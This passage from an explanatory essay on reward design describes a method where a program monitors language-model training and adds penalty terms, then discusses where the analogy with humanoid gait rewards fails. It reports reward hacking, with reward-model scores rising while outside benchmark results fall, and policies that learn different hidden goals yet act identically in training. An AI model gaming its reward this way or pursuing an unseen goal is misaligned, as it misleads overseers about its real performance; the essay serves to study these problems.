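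The tests covered clinical counseling and creative writing. When training used the reward model alone, the reward score kept rising, but results on outside benchmarks eventually fell. Adding the penalties allowed longer training and improved those results. The method resembles the long lists of reward terms used for humanoids, except that a program monitors the behavior and writes the new terms. It can therefore catch only faults that a language model can recognize in the responses.

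### Where the analogy with gaits breaks down

Gaits are an unusually easy case for all these methods. Anyone can see flailing arms within a second or two, so researchers can adjust the reward the same afternoon. A mistake in a long legal analysis or a large computer program may take an expert hours to find. Some gait faults are hard to see, such as pushing off with the knees in a walk that otherwise looks human, but researchers can measure them with standard instruments.

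Good examples of movement are also easy to get, sometimes from a phone video. For a task that nobody can yet do well, there may be no good examples to record. A reference model trained on ordinary attempts would then tend to keep the policy at ordinary performance, because the penalty is the same for an excellent solution and a cheat if both are equally unlikely under the reference model.

A more basic difference is that a natural gait is largely what the designer wants from the style reward, so that part of the problem is solved if the robot moves like the people in the recordings. In many other tasks, resemblance to good examples is only a sign of what the designer wants. For example, a medical answer can have the tone, length and structure of a good answer and still recommend the wrong dose.

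Resemblance is also weak evidence of a policy's goal. Because many rewards fit the same behavior, two policies can pursue different goals yet act identically in every recorded situation. Suppose one delivery robot has learned to reach the customer and another has learned to follow the sidewalk, and every recorded route follows the sidewalk to the customer's door. Both would walk naturally and deliver every package. They would differ only when the sidewalk led somewhere else, and improving either robot's gait would not reveal the difference earlier.
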